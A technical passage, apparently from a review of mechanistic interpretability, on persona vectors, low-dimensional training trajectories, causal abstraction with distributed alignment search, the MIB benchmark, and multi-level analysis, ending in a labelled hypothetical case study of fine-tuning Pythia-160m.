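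$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the stream strengthens the trait, and subtracting one suppresses it. Researchers can also monitor the trait without changing the model, by measuring how far each state $h_t$ lies along the direction:

$$p_t = \frac{h_t \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If $p_t$ averages 0.2 in a model's first reply, 0.6 in its fifth and 1.1 in its tenth, the conversation seems to be moving the model towards the trait. Measuring the same average on a fixed set of prompts before and after fine-tuning gives a one-dimensional trajectory of training.

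One set of persona vectors has a vector for each end of the five scales in the Big Five model of personality. Adding and subtracting these vectors can control several traits at once.

Unlike a principal component, a persona vector has an intended meaning from the start, and steering can test whether it affects behaviour. It is also easier to find again at another checkpoint or in another training run, because repeating the procedure with the same prompts gives a corresponding direction without matching any neurons. The procedure may still pick up other differences between the two groups of responses, such as length or tone. As with the refusal direction, it may find only one of several ways the model represents the trait.

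Keeping the old vector after the model changes is riskier. Suppose a trait lies along (1, 0) before fine-tuning and (0.6, 0.8) afterwards, with a strength of 1 both times. Its strength along the old vector falls from 1 to 0.6, although only its direction has changed. Features in Pythia rotate during pretraining, so this is a realistic concern over long stretches of training. Researchers can guard against it by recomputing the vector at each checkpoint and reporting its angle to the old one and the trait's strength along the new one.

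### Thousands of classifiers on one manifold

Networks are easier to compare by their predictions than by their weights or activations. Classifiers for the same task give probabilities for the same classes on the same images, so their predictions share the same axes without any need to align the networks first.

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared 2,296 training configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They varied the architecture, size, optimiser, batch size, regularisation, data augmentation and random seed. Saving each network at about 70 points in training gave 151,407 models. They described each model by the class probabilities it assigns to the 50,000 training images. Nine of the ten probabilities for each image are free, because the ten sum to one, so each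 model is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions.

They measured the distance between models $P$ and $Q$ by how much their predictions overlap:

$$d(P,Q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_n(c)\,q_n(c)}$$

Here $p_n(c)$ and $q_n(c)$ are the probabilities that the two models give class $c$ for image $n$. Identical predictions give a distance of 0. A model that gives every class the same probability, 10%, is at a distance of $-\log\sqrt{0.1}$, or 1.15, from the correct labels.

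Networks also train at different speeds. If one network follows exactly the same path as another but twice as fast, comparing them step by step makes the paths look different. Mao and colleagues therefore replaced training time with progress $s$, which runs from 0 for a model that knows nothing to 1 for the correct labels. To find a model's progress, they located the nearest point on the shortest route between these two extremes. They then compared two networks, $u$ and $v$, at equal progress:

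$$d_{\text{traj}}(u,v) = \int_0^1 d\bigl(P_{u(s)},P_{v(s)}\bigr)\,ds$$

A variant of PCA that works from pairwise distances captured 76% of the distances' structure in three dimensions and 98% in 50. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, with 792 models and a thousand classes, three dimensions captured 84%. Architecture influenced a network's path the most, while the optimiser and regularisation had much less effect. A larger residual network followed nearly the same path as a smaller one but made more progress with each update. Networks that had first learned random labels quickly joined the same manifold when they trained on the correct labels.

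Random walks cannot explain this result, because thousands of independent walks in such a large space would each move in their own directions, and no three dimensions could capture most of the differences between them. Some similarity is inevitable, since the networks start with nearly uniform predictions and the successful ones end near the correct labels. But all the networks' paths were far from the shortest route between those two points, so the shared start and end cannot fully explain the similarity.

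Different architectures don't necessarily generalise alike. The median training error was 1.5% or lower for every architecture, but the median error on new images ranged from 9.6% for large residual networks to 39.7% for fully connected ones. The paths of different architectures were also easier to tell apart on new images, where three dimensions captured 63% of the structure.

This finding may not carry over to language models. The networks are all image classifiers, and most of the models that lay far from the manifold late in training were trained with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models.

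### Linear models take a similar path

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, investigated why training trajectories are low-dimensional. Limited capacity cannot explain this, because deep networks can fit even random labels. They trained linear models on the same images and found that these moved over a similar manifold, although clear differences remained.

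A linear model is simple enough to analyse exactly. In linear regression, let $r_t$ be the list of errors on all the training examples after $t$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$. Then

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \alpha K)\,r_t$$

where the matrix $K$ records how similar the training inputs are to each other. Along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, every step multiplies the error by $1 - \alpha\lambda$.

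With eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.5, ten training steps reduce the error along the first eigenvector by 99.9%, along the second by 40% and along the third by 5%. Most of the movement is therefore in one or two directions. The eigenvalues of real images, text and sounds fall off steeply too. The trajectory's dimension also depends on the number of training steps and on the size of the initial weights relative to those the model has to learn.

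A linear model has no hidden neurons, attention heads or circuits, yet it follows a path similar to that of a deep network. Two networks with similar paths may have only the data and the task in common, so researchers who use trajectories as their unit of analysis cannot conclude from this similarity that the networks learned the same mechanism.

### Modes of weight change

Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, connects the path of a model's weights to changes in its outputs. The method has four steps:

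1. Subtract the weights at each checkpoint from those at the next: $v_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$.
2. Decompose these updates into modes. A mode $u_k$ is a direction in which many weights move together in fixed proportions, and its amplitude $a_{k,t}$ is how far they move at step $t$, so that $v_t = \sum_k a_{k,t}\,u_k$.
3. Estimate what each mode does to the output on input $x$ at that point in training: $g_{k,t}(x) = a_{k,t}\,J(x,\theta_t)\,u_k$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.
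4. Turn the squared sizes of these effects into shares $\rho_k$ and compute the participation ratio, $1/\sum_k \rho_k^2$.

The method analyses updates rather than positions, so it avoids the effect of summing updates over time, which makes even a random walk look low-dimensional. Updates of equal size, all at right angles to each other, would have no leading modes.

Honarvar applied it to 675 transformers with about 13,000 to 39,000 parameters each, thousands of times smaller than Pythia-160m. All of them learned their training examples perfectly. The average participation ratio was 3.8 for copying a token, 11.0 for an induction task and 13.0 for memorising random labels, so the more complicated tasks spread the change in output over more modes.

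To test whether the leading modes matter, Honarvar restarted training from the same initial weights and removed certain directions from every update. This experiment used an induction task, a model with 13,472 parameters and five seeds. Accuracy on held-out examples after 7,000 steps was:

| Directions removed | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading modes | 29.8% | 21.5% | 38.6% |
| Modes with similar movement but less effect on the output | 89.1% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
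| Leading modes with their weights shuffled within each tensor | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

Without removal, accuracy was 95.7%. The two controls make this stronger evidence than a low-dimensional plot, because they show that the particular combination of weights matters. However, removing five leading modes did less damage than removing three. Training also stopped at 10,000 steps, so the models might have recovered later. Finding the modes requires a completed run before the training can be repeated without them.

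Honarvar then used 51 public checkpoints of Pythia-70M. The 20 leading modes explained 96.7% of the variance in how the model's outputs had changed since the start of training, and the participation ratio was 5.09. But outputs rebuilt from these modes matched the model's most likely token on none of the 128 test texts. The variance covers all 50,304 possible tokens, while the prediction depends only on which token has the highest score. With more checkpoints, a more accurate calculation and 80 of 100 modes, agreement rose to 64.1%.

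At equal size, the five modes with the largest effect on the output explained 72.8% of the variance in new texts, while the five that moved most explained 13.4%. Ordinary PCA on a model's weights would favour the modes that move most, so it could miss much of what changes the model's behaviour.

Honarvar did not test whether the same modes recur in another run. To find out, researchers would have to either match the neurons of the two runs first or compare the modes by their effects on the outputs.

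### Similar curves with different futures

If a few coordinates fully described the state of a training run, two runs with the same coordinates would continue in the same way on the same data. Loss and accuracy don't seem to meet this standard. In *Training, learning and inference*, Wang (2026) compared states from thirteen training runs of nanoGPT, a small language model. States with similar loss, accuracy or number of training steps could develop differently afterwards. An ability could also appear, decline and later recover.

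This evidence is weak because Wang gives no figures for how similar the states were or how far they later diverged, and the paper's single author draws very broad conclusions from it, including a unified theory of training and inference. The finding is plausible, since loss and accuracy leave out most of the information in the weights and the optimiser's memory of earlier gradients. Wang also reports that pausing updates to the weights or the optimiser delayed the appearance of an ability by 800 to 1,800 steps in three tests, while changing the limit on gradient size did not reproduce the delays.

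Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) report a related result from reinforcement learning in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*. They briefly raised the learning rate for three algorithms that had reached comparable performance on a simulated running task. One collapsed and the other two stayed stable. Since the algorithms differ, this shows only that performance is a poor guide to stability. They also found that a low-dimensional summary of several training signals shifted before performance collapsed, but they saw this by looking back at completed runs, not by forecasting.

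A coordinate can describe the path well and still not allow prediction. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, trained a network of about 50,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. They gave pairs of networks initial weights that differed by at most $10^{-8}$. At some learning rates, the distance between the two sets of weights grew exponentially. A single number per training step, calculated from the distances between snapshots, reproduced this growth. But the initial networks would have been indistinguishable on any plot, so researchers could not have predicted where each run would go from a coarse summary of its starting point. The growing distance also doesn't show that the networks behaved differently, because two networks with different weights may still compute much the same function.

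In Pythia, roles moved between attention heads, and the features behind verb agreement changed, while performance stayed steady. This is more convincing evidence than Wang's that such performance scores leave out much of a model's state.

### What produces the path

A trajectory doesn't show which parts of the model produce it. Suppose a coordinate is the sum of two neurons' activations. In model A the activations are 3 and 1, and in model B they are 1 and 3, so the coordinate is 4 in both and the models look identical on the plot. Ablating the first neuron reveals the difference, because it lowers the coordinate to 1 in A and 3 in B.

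Some methods cannot identify specific parts of a network. The manifold of image classifiers describes only predictions, and Honarvar acknowledges that Mode Dynamics does not assign its modes to components or circuits. PCA on activations gives each neuron a weight in each principal component, but a neuron with a large weight may merely vary along with the neurons that perform the computation.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes an experiment on mice that shows how disturbing the path can tell researchers more than observing it alone. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in both halves of its motor cortex predicts what the movement will be. Each half might maintain this activity alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. All three could produce the same undisturbed path.

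When Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one half, the activity moved away from its usual path but quickly returned once the silencing ended. When they silenced both halves, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. They concluded that the halves are partly redundant and that each can restore the other. In a transformer, the equivalent would be to ablate particular heads or neurons and measure whether, and where, the activity returns to its usual path.

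## Testing whether a coarse description agrees with a fine one

One description of how Pythia-160m handles "John gave a drink to" has three steps, and another lists the heads and MLP blocks involved. Researchers can use the two together only if they describe the same mechanism. Tigges and colleagues checked this by measuring how much of each step the expected heads accounted for. Causal abstraction offers a more general test, in which researchers change one variable in the coarse description, make the matching change inside the network, and check whether both give the same answer.

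### Mapping an algorithm onto a network

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines a causal model as a set of variables with an equation for each. To intervene on a variable, a researcher replaces its equation with a fixed value. Both a network and a simple algorithm fit this definition, so the same kind of experiment works on either.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, connect the two with an alignment. Each variable $X$ of the algorithm gets its own set $\Pi_X$ of parts of the network, and no two sets overlap. A function then translates the values of those parts into a value of $X$. Together, these functions form a map $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ on the network that has a counterpart $\omega(i)$ in the algorithm,

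$$\tau\bigl(\mathcal{N}_i(x)\bigr) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_i(x)$ is the state of the network on input $x$ after the intervention, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}(x)$ is the state of the algorithm after the matching intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

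The map can discard detail by ignoring some parts of the network, by merging several parts into one variable, or by merging several values into one. For example, if a variable stands for $a + b$, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) both become 3.

### Swapping a sum between two inputs

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a researcher thinks it first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. The researcher also guesses which part of the network carries $S$.

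To test both ideas, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6, and on (4, 5, 6), where it is 15. They then run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but set the part thought to carry $S$ to the value it had on (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, this swap changes $S$ from 3 to 9 and leaves $c$ at 3, so the network should output 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the part does nothing, and an output of 15 would suggest that it also carries $c$.

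An output of 12 doesn't distinguish $a + b$ from $b + c$ or $a + c$. All three numbers rise by 3 between the two inputs, so swapping any of these sums would give 12. With (4, 6, 9) as the second input, swapping $a + b$ should give 13, $b + c$ should give 16 and $a + c$ should give 15. The choice of inputs determines which hypotheses the test can rule out.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

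$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_S\leftarrow \Pi_S(x')}(x) = \mathcal{H}_{S\leftarrow S(x')}(x)\Bigr]$$

Each pair in the set $D$ has an input $x$, which the network runs on, and an input $x'$, which supplies the value swapped in. If 90 of 100 swaps give the predicted output, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 90%.

### Searching for the carrier

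The carrier of a variable need not be a neuron. Suppose the network stores $S$ and $c$ in two neurons, but along tilted axes:

$$n_1 = 0.6\,S - 0.8\,c, \qquad n_2 = 0.8\,S + 0.6\,c$$

The next layer computes $-0.2\,n_1 + 1.4\,n_2$, which equals $S + c$. Here is what happens on (1, 2, 3) when the researcher swaps in values from (4, 5, 6):

| What the swap replaces | Neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
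| Nothing | (−0.6, 4.2) | 6 |
| Neuron 1 | (0.6, 4.2) | 5.76 |
| Neuron 2 | (−0.6, 10.8) | 15.24 |
| Both neurons | (0.6, 10.8) | 15 |
| The component along (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 9) | 12 |

Only the last swap gives the predicted answer. A researcher who tested neurons alone would wrongly conclude that the network never computes $a + b$.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent. It learns an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the activation vector $h$ into new coordinates, and reserves some of these coordinates for the variable. A mask $m$ has ones at the reserved coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The swap replaces the reserved coordinates and rotates the result back:

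$$h_{\text{new}} = R^\top\bigl[(1-m)\odot R\,h(x) + m\odot R\,h(x')\bigr]$$

Training adjusts only $R$, not the network's own weights, so that the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as allowing the remaining coordinates to include a subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

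*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to replace brute-force search over neurons. DAS found perfect alignments for variables representing whether two objects are equal and whether one word entails another, as "puppy" entails "dog". The entailment representation broke down into representations of the individual words, but the equality representation did not.

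Researchers using DAS must choose the size of the subspace in advance. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size too, by training a mask whose entries can take any value between 0 and 1. The resulting subspaces can be large. In a test on indirect objects in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), the learned subspace took up about 15% of the available dimensions for the position of a name and 47% for the name itself.

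With DAS, researchers can compare training runs without matching any units between them. They can repeat the search in the second network with the same algorithm and inputs, and $S$ means the same thing in both. But the comparison is useful only if the search can fail in a network that doesn't compute $S$.

### Comparing units on one benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, used IIA to compare several units on the same variables. In its multiple-choice task, the algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the original question has options A to D, and a second question has options W to Z with the correct answer at X. Replacing the position variable with its value from the second question should make the model answer B, the second option in the original question, while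 replacing the answer variable should make it answer X.

For addition, the variable is the carry from the ones column. Replacing the carry in "17+25=" with the carry from "30+47=" should change the answer from 42 to 32, because 0 + 7 carries nothing. Other variables are the country, continent and language of a city.

DAS learned a new subspace for each variable. For the other units, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask that chose which ones to swap, and as a baseline they swapped the entire vector. These are the IIA scores for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, averaged over layers:

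| Variable | Learned subspace | Single coordinates | SAE features | Principal components | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions: position | 74 | 69 | 55 | 72 | 47 |
| Science questions: answer | 88 | 85 | 74 | 84 | 68 |
| Colour questions: position | 77 | 66 | 58 | 53 | 46 |
| Colour questions: answer | 94 | 86 | 80 | 65 | 77 |
| Addition: carried one | 54 | 47 | 38 | 37 | 35 |
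| City: continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 62 | 53 |
| City: country | 58 | 53 | 50 | 48 | 47 |
| City: language | 63 | 58 | 55 | 53 | 47 |

On every variable, the learned subspace scored highest and single coordinates beat SAE features. The ranking was similar in Gemma 2 2B, except that no method could find the variable for the carried one. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have such a variable, or may represent it nonlinearly.

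They conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons as a unit, but they use "neuron" to mean any coordinate of a hidden vector. These tests used the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special role in the computation, so the result is little evidence about MLP neurons. The result is still poor for SAEs because features are supposed to be more meaningful than arbitrary coordinates. The SAEs came from two public collections, and others might do better.

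DAS also had the advantage of fitting its directions to each variable, while the other methods could only choose from a fixed list. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat its score as a ceiling when comparing methods that learn features without supervision.

The scores are hard to compare across rows because chance levels differ. For the city variables, about half the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap with no effect would score around 50%. A score of 58% for country is therefore only modest evidence.

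The benchmark also tested attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Four heads carry two signals about the subject of a sentence, its position and its name. Assigning whole heads to each signal partly separated the two signals. Assigning subspaces within the heads worked better, reducing the average squared error in predicting the model's preference between the two names from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name.

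In a separate part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of connections between them. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, they measured how far a circuit's faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuit sizes. The average gap was 0.03 for connections and 0.38 for components, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Part of the difference between connections and components comes from how they count circuit size, since including one component counts as including all its outgoing connections.

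In a later competition based on the benchmark, one team improved on DAS by adding nonlinear functions to it. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that the simpler of the team's two methods raised the average score in Llama from 75% to 84% for continent, from 58% to 70% for country and from 63% to 72% for language. It did not help with the carry-the-one variable, where it scored 53%. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods may be powerful enough to find a variable that the model doesn't have, and call for more controls.

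### A map that fits any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* why this risk is serious. They prove that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof's other main assumptions are that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input, that for any desired output each layer has a state that produces it, and that the network has enough parts in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

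Informally, the map can act as a lookup table. Because the hidden state identifies the input, the map can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have. After the swap, the map only has to output a hidden state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

Such maps exist in theory, but training may not find them, and they may not work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different kinds and tested them on held-out examples. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, two of the three candidate algorithms fitted the network's early layers much better than its third layer. With nonlinear maps, both fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the results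 no longer suggested where the computation took place. The most complex maps also reached over 80% on a network with random weights.

The remaining algorithm, which copies the first object before computing the answer, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the object's identity was present in the network but the map was too small to extract it, so the low score may not rule out the algorithm.

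They repeated the test on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm checks whether the names in a sentence follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, then picks the name to output. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The maps also aligned it, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights, so its score doesn't show when the model learned the task. Simpler nonlinear maps scored perfectly only at later checkpoints, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

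A high IIA is therefore informative only if the researcher restricts the map. Linear maps, the usual choice, assume that the network represents its variables linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are represented nonlinearly. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Even linear maps have sometimes scored above chance on random networks. Researchers can run the same search on an untrained copy of the model and report the difference. When comparing checkpoints, they can also test how simple a map can be and still work, since this changed during training even when the score of the most powerful map did not.

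### Several algorithms that all pass

Restricting the map to linear functions does not guarantee a unique explanation. For example, a network might have three neurons that hold $a$, $b$ and $c$, and an output that adds all three at once. Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0) always replaces $a + b$, so the hypothesis that the network first adds $a$ and $b$ scores 100%. The hypothesis that it first adds $b$ and $c$ also scores 100%, because swapping the component along (0, 1, 1) replaces $b + c$. These are different algorithms, and the network uses neither of them.

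Swapping only the carrier's first neuron between (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) gives 9, which shows that the layer still holds $a$ separately. In a layer that held only $a + b$ and $c$, no swap could change $a$ independently. The paper that introduced DAS uses the same idea when it breaks its entailment representation down into individual words.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues study this problem more generally. They find that several incompatible circuits can pass the same test, and that many different algorithms can align with one network. They call the approach behind DAS "what-then-where" because researchers start with an algorithm and then look for it in the network. A perfect score for one algorithm therefore doesn't show whether an untested algorithm would score just as well.

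A swap can also succeed for a misleading reason, which Makelov and colleagues (2023) called an interpretability illusion. Suppose neuron 1 equals a variable but does not affect the output, while neuron 2 affects the output but is 0 on every input, so neither neuron passes the variable on. If the variable is 0, swapping in the component along (1, 1) from an input where it is 1 changes the neurons from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the output changes because neuron 2 is now active. Researchers can check for such cases by testing whether each part of the direction both varies with the variable and affects the output on its own. The reply to Makelov and colleagues disputes how much this illusion counts against DAS.

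### What a successful swap supports

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* separates causal relevance from causal role. A part is relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, but parts with very different roles can pass that test. For example, temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes problems from which the birds recover. Temporary silencing has its effect partly because it disturbs other circuits, so the effect does not reliably show what the region itself does.

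To establish a part's role, researchers should state what operation it performs, design interventions for which rival accounts predict different results, and predict which quantities will stay the same. An interchange intervention suits this better than an ablation because the algorithm implies a specific output. If ablating the supposed carrier of $a + b$ ruins the answer, that shows only that the carrier matters, whereas getting 13 on the input (4, 6, 9) after swapping in the carrier's value from another input shows that it behaves like $a + b$ and not like $b + c$.

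This still doesn't show how the network computed the sum, or that the same part carries it on other kinds of input. Mueller and colleagues also leave out examples that the model answers incorrectly, so their benchmark doesn't test whether a description explains the model's mistakes. Finding the same variable in two training runs supports the claim that both networks respond in the same way to changes in it, but not the stronger claim that they share a mechanism.

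### Units made of roles and fillers

Each variable so far occupies its own subspace. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tested a unit with more internal structure. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" by adding one direction for each word, "dogs chase cats" would produce the same vector, so the model must also represent which word is the subject and which is the object.

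McCoy and colleagues describe such a representation as a set of fillers (here, the words) in roles (such as subject and object). Each filler has a vector $f_i$ and each role has a vector $r_i$. The tensor product $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and a linear map turns the sum of these products into the model's activation vector:

$$E = W\Bigl(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Bigr) + b$$

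In the simplest case, the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the first and second positions have the role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). CA is then (3, 1) and AC is (1, 3), whereas adding the letters' values without roles would give 4 for both.

One could instead give every combination, such as "cats as subject", its own direction. With 10,000 words and 10 roles, this would take 100,000 directions, while the role-filler scheme needs only 10,010 vectors and one rule for combining them.

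To test whether a network uses this scheme, McCoy and colleagues fit the equation to its activation vectors, replace the real vectors with the equation's output, and check whether the network behaves the same. They report that behaviour changed little if at all, both in small networks trained to manipulate lists and in large language models. They studied seven language models and examined one, GPT-OSS-20b, in detail on arithmetic, logic, code and language.

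They also edited the network's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, and the network then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". When they fitted the equation on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still worked when "scientist" was the subject. This gives some protection against the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified, because a map that had only memorised combinations would fail on a new one.

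Two fits of the same model could still give different role vectors, because $W$ can undo any rotation of them, as with the residual stream. The list of roles and the way they combine with fillers would stay the same. To compare two training runs, researchers would therefore keep the list, fit new vectors in each model, and check whether moving "clever" from one role to another has the same effect in both.

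## Combining levels in one analysis

Researchers don't have to use one unit throughout an analysis, because they can test whether a coarse description of a network agrees with a fine one. They can first use quantities that are easy to match over the whole period of interest, such as a behavioural score or a trajectory, to find when something changes. They can then look at heads, features or neurons at a few checkpoints around that time to find what changed.

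A study by Chen and colleagues (2024), described by Biderman and colleagues, comes close to this pattern. The researchers noticed that language models develop internal syntactic structure suddenly, and that a jump in grammatical ability follows. They then changed when the structure develops and confirmed that it helps cause the jump.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends that researchers check the levels next to the one where a result appeared, though they don't need to search every level. If one selective neuron seems to explain a behaviour, they should check whether the rest of the population carries the same information. Rigotti and colleagues (2013), for example, could still read task variables from a population of prefrontal cortex neurons after excluding the individually selective ones. Researchers should also check whether a few neurons or a small circuit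 would be enough to explain a behaviour that seems to depend on a pattern across the whole population.

Each of these checks needs an intervention, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. The same paper gives an example from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of these signals predict how people categorise it.

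### Five units compared

| Unit | How to find it again | What it leaves out | Extra training | Best use | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | by index within a run, by correlation between seeds | most of what other seeds share, since few neurons have a close counterpart | none | tracing one behaviour in one model | its label holds on one kind of text only |
| Attention head | by index within a run, by role score anywhere | which part of the head does the job | none | following a role over many checkpoints | the role moves, or other heads compensate for an ablation |
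| MLP block | by layer | everything inside the block | none | locating a change roughly | the block looks stable while its contents change |
| Learned feature | by direction or activations, or by a shared index in a crosscoder | whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct | a dictionary for each checkpoint, or one crosscoder for several | naming what changed between a few checkpoints | a new dictionary divides the same subspace differently |
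| Trajectory | by running the same prompts, then rotating the axes if necessary | which parts produce the path | none | finding when something changed | a random walk gives an equally smooth path |

One reason to use these units at different stages is that they require different amounts of computation and human effort. Trajectories and role scores need so little computation that they can be calculated at every checkpoint. A crosscoder that covers three checkpoints takes about a seventh of the computation of one that covers 20. Neurons are easy to record, but understanding a few hundred of them takes a great deal of human effort.

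### Marr's levels and the size of the parts

The idea of analysing a network at several levels has a long history in neuroscience. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretability researchers should adopt it, using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed. They illustrate the levels with a cash register:

- The computational level describes what the system does. The register adds numbers.
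- The algorithmic level describes how it represents the numbers and which steps it takes. It might use decimal digits, start from the right and carry to the next column.
- The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as gears or silicon circuits.

He et al. argue that no single level gives a full understanding. For example, neuroscientists mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. Some regularities also exist only in groups. A bird in a flock may follow the rule "steer towards the average heading of your neighbours", which nobody could discover by studying one bird.

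Findings at one level also constrain explanations at another. Research on vision began with behavioural tests that identified many separate abilities. Brain recordings then linked recognising objects to one pathway and tracking their movement to another. This led researchers to run narrower behavioural tests, which showed that people recognise a simple object in the centre of their view very quickly. The speed suggested that recognition relies mostly on a single forward pass through the pathway, which ruled out many algorithms.

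#### A larger part is not a higher level

Marr's levels are easy to confuse with the size of a unit. He et al. place single units, attention heads, weights and whole layers all at the implementation level. A researcher who moves from one neuron to an MLP block is studying a larger part of the network, but still at the implementation level rather than the algorithmic one.

A researcher has to choose both the size of the parts to study and the kind of question to ask about them, because small and large parts can both perform a step in an algorithm. In Pythia-160m, for example, "head (4,6)" names a part, "name-mover" names a step in an algorithm, and "predicts who received the drink" describes the task.

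This distinction helps explain what stayed the same in Pythia while its heads changed roles. The steps of the algorithm remained stable, and a description of larger parts would not have captured them.

#### Where the framework is weak

Researchers can draw the boundaries between Marr's levels in different places. For example, image classifiers often rely on texture where people rely on shape. Researchers could call this a difference in algorithm, if both have the task of recognising objects, or a difference at the computational level, if the classifier's task is to recognise textures. He et al. think either description can be justified. They also suggest that the line between algorithm and implementation may be less clear in artificial networks than in brains, because artificial neurons are so simple.

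Neuroscientists also disagree about where to start. He et al. favour starting with behaviour and think interpretability research has neglected the computational level. To study deception in a language model, for example, they would first define it and measure when it occurs, then ask whether all cases share one algorithm, and use both results to guide the search for circuits. György Buzsáki has argued for starting with neurons, because everyday terms such as "memory" may not correspond to anything the brain does.

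They argue mostly from what worked in brain research. They do not compare a multi-level analysis of a language model with a single-level one, so it is still unclear how much the extra levels help.

### A worked example: 20 checkpoints of fine-tuning

The following example and its numbers are hypothetical. A team fine-tunes Pythia-160m on the scripts of plays and saves 20 checkpoints. Afterwards, the model is worse at identifying indirect objects. For example, it now prefers "John" to "Mary" in the prompt about John and Mary. The team wants to know why.

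Before looking inside the model, the team writes down which units it will examine, which controls it will use and what result would count as success. It sets aside 1,000 prompts for searching and another 1,000 for testing. It also repeats the fine-tuning twice with the data in a different order and leaves these two runs unexamined until the end.

#### Finding when the change happens

The team measures accuracy at every checkpoint. It stays near 95% up to checkpoint 11, falls to 78% at checkpoint 12 and changes little after that. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about one percentage point, so noise cannot explain the 17-point fall.

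The team also measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary text move between neighbouring checkpoints. It uses these steps instead of the positions because positions would form a smooth path even in a random walk. The steps from checkpoint 3 to 4 and from 11 to 12 are unusually large. Only the second coincides with the fall in accuracy, so the team concentrates on it. This large step on ordinary text also indicates that the change at checkpoint 12 affects more than the test prompts.

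#### From behaviour to heads

Next, the team scores all 144 heads for the roles in the indirect-object circuit. The induction heads and name-movers score as before, but four S-inhibition heads in layer 6, which normally steer the name-movers away from "John", now have a much weaker effect.

To test whether this matters, the team runs checkpoint 12 on each prompt but replaces the four heads' outputs with their outputs from checkpoint 11. Accuracy rises to 92%. Doing the same with four other heads in the layer has no effect.

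The team then copies the four heads' *weights* from checkpoint 11 into checkpoint 12, and accuracy rises only to 79%. The heads have therefore hardly changed, and the cause must be in the input they read from the residual stream. Role scores alone could not have shown whether the heads or their input had changed.

#### From heads to features

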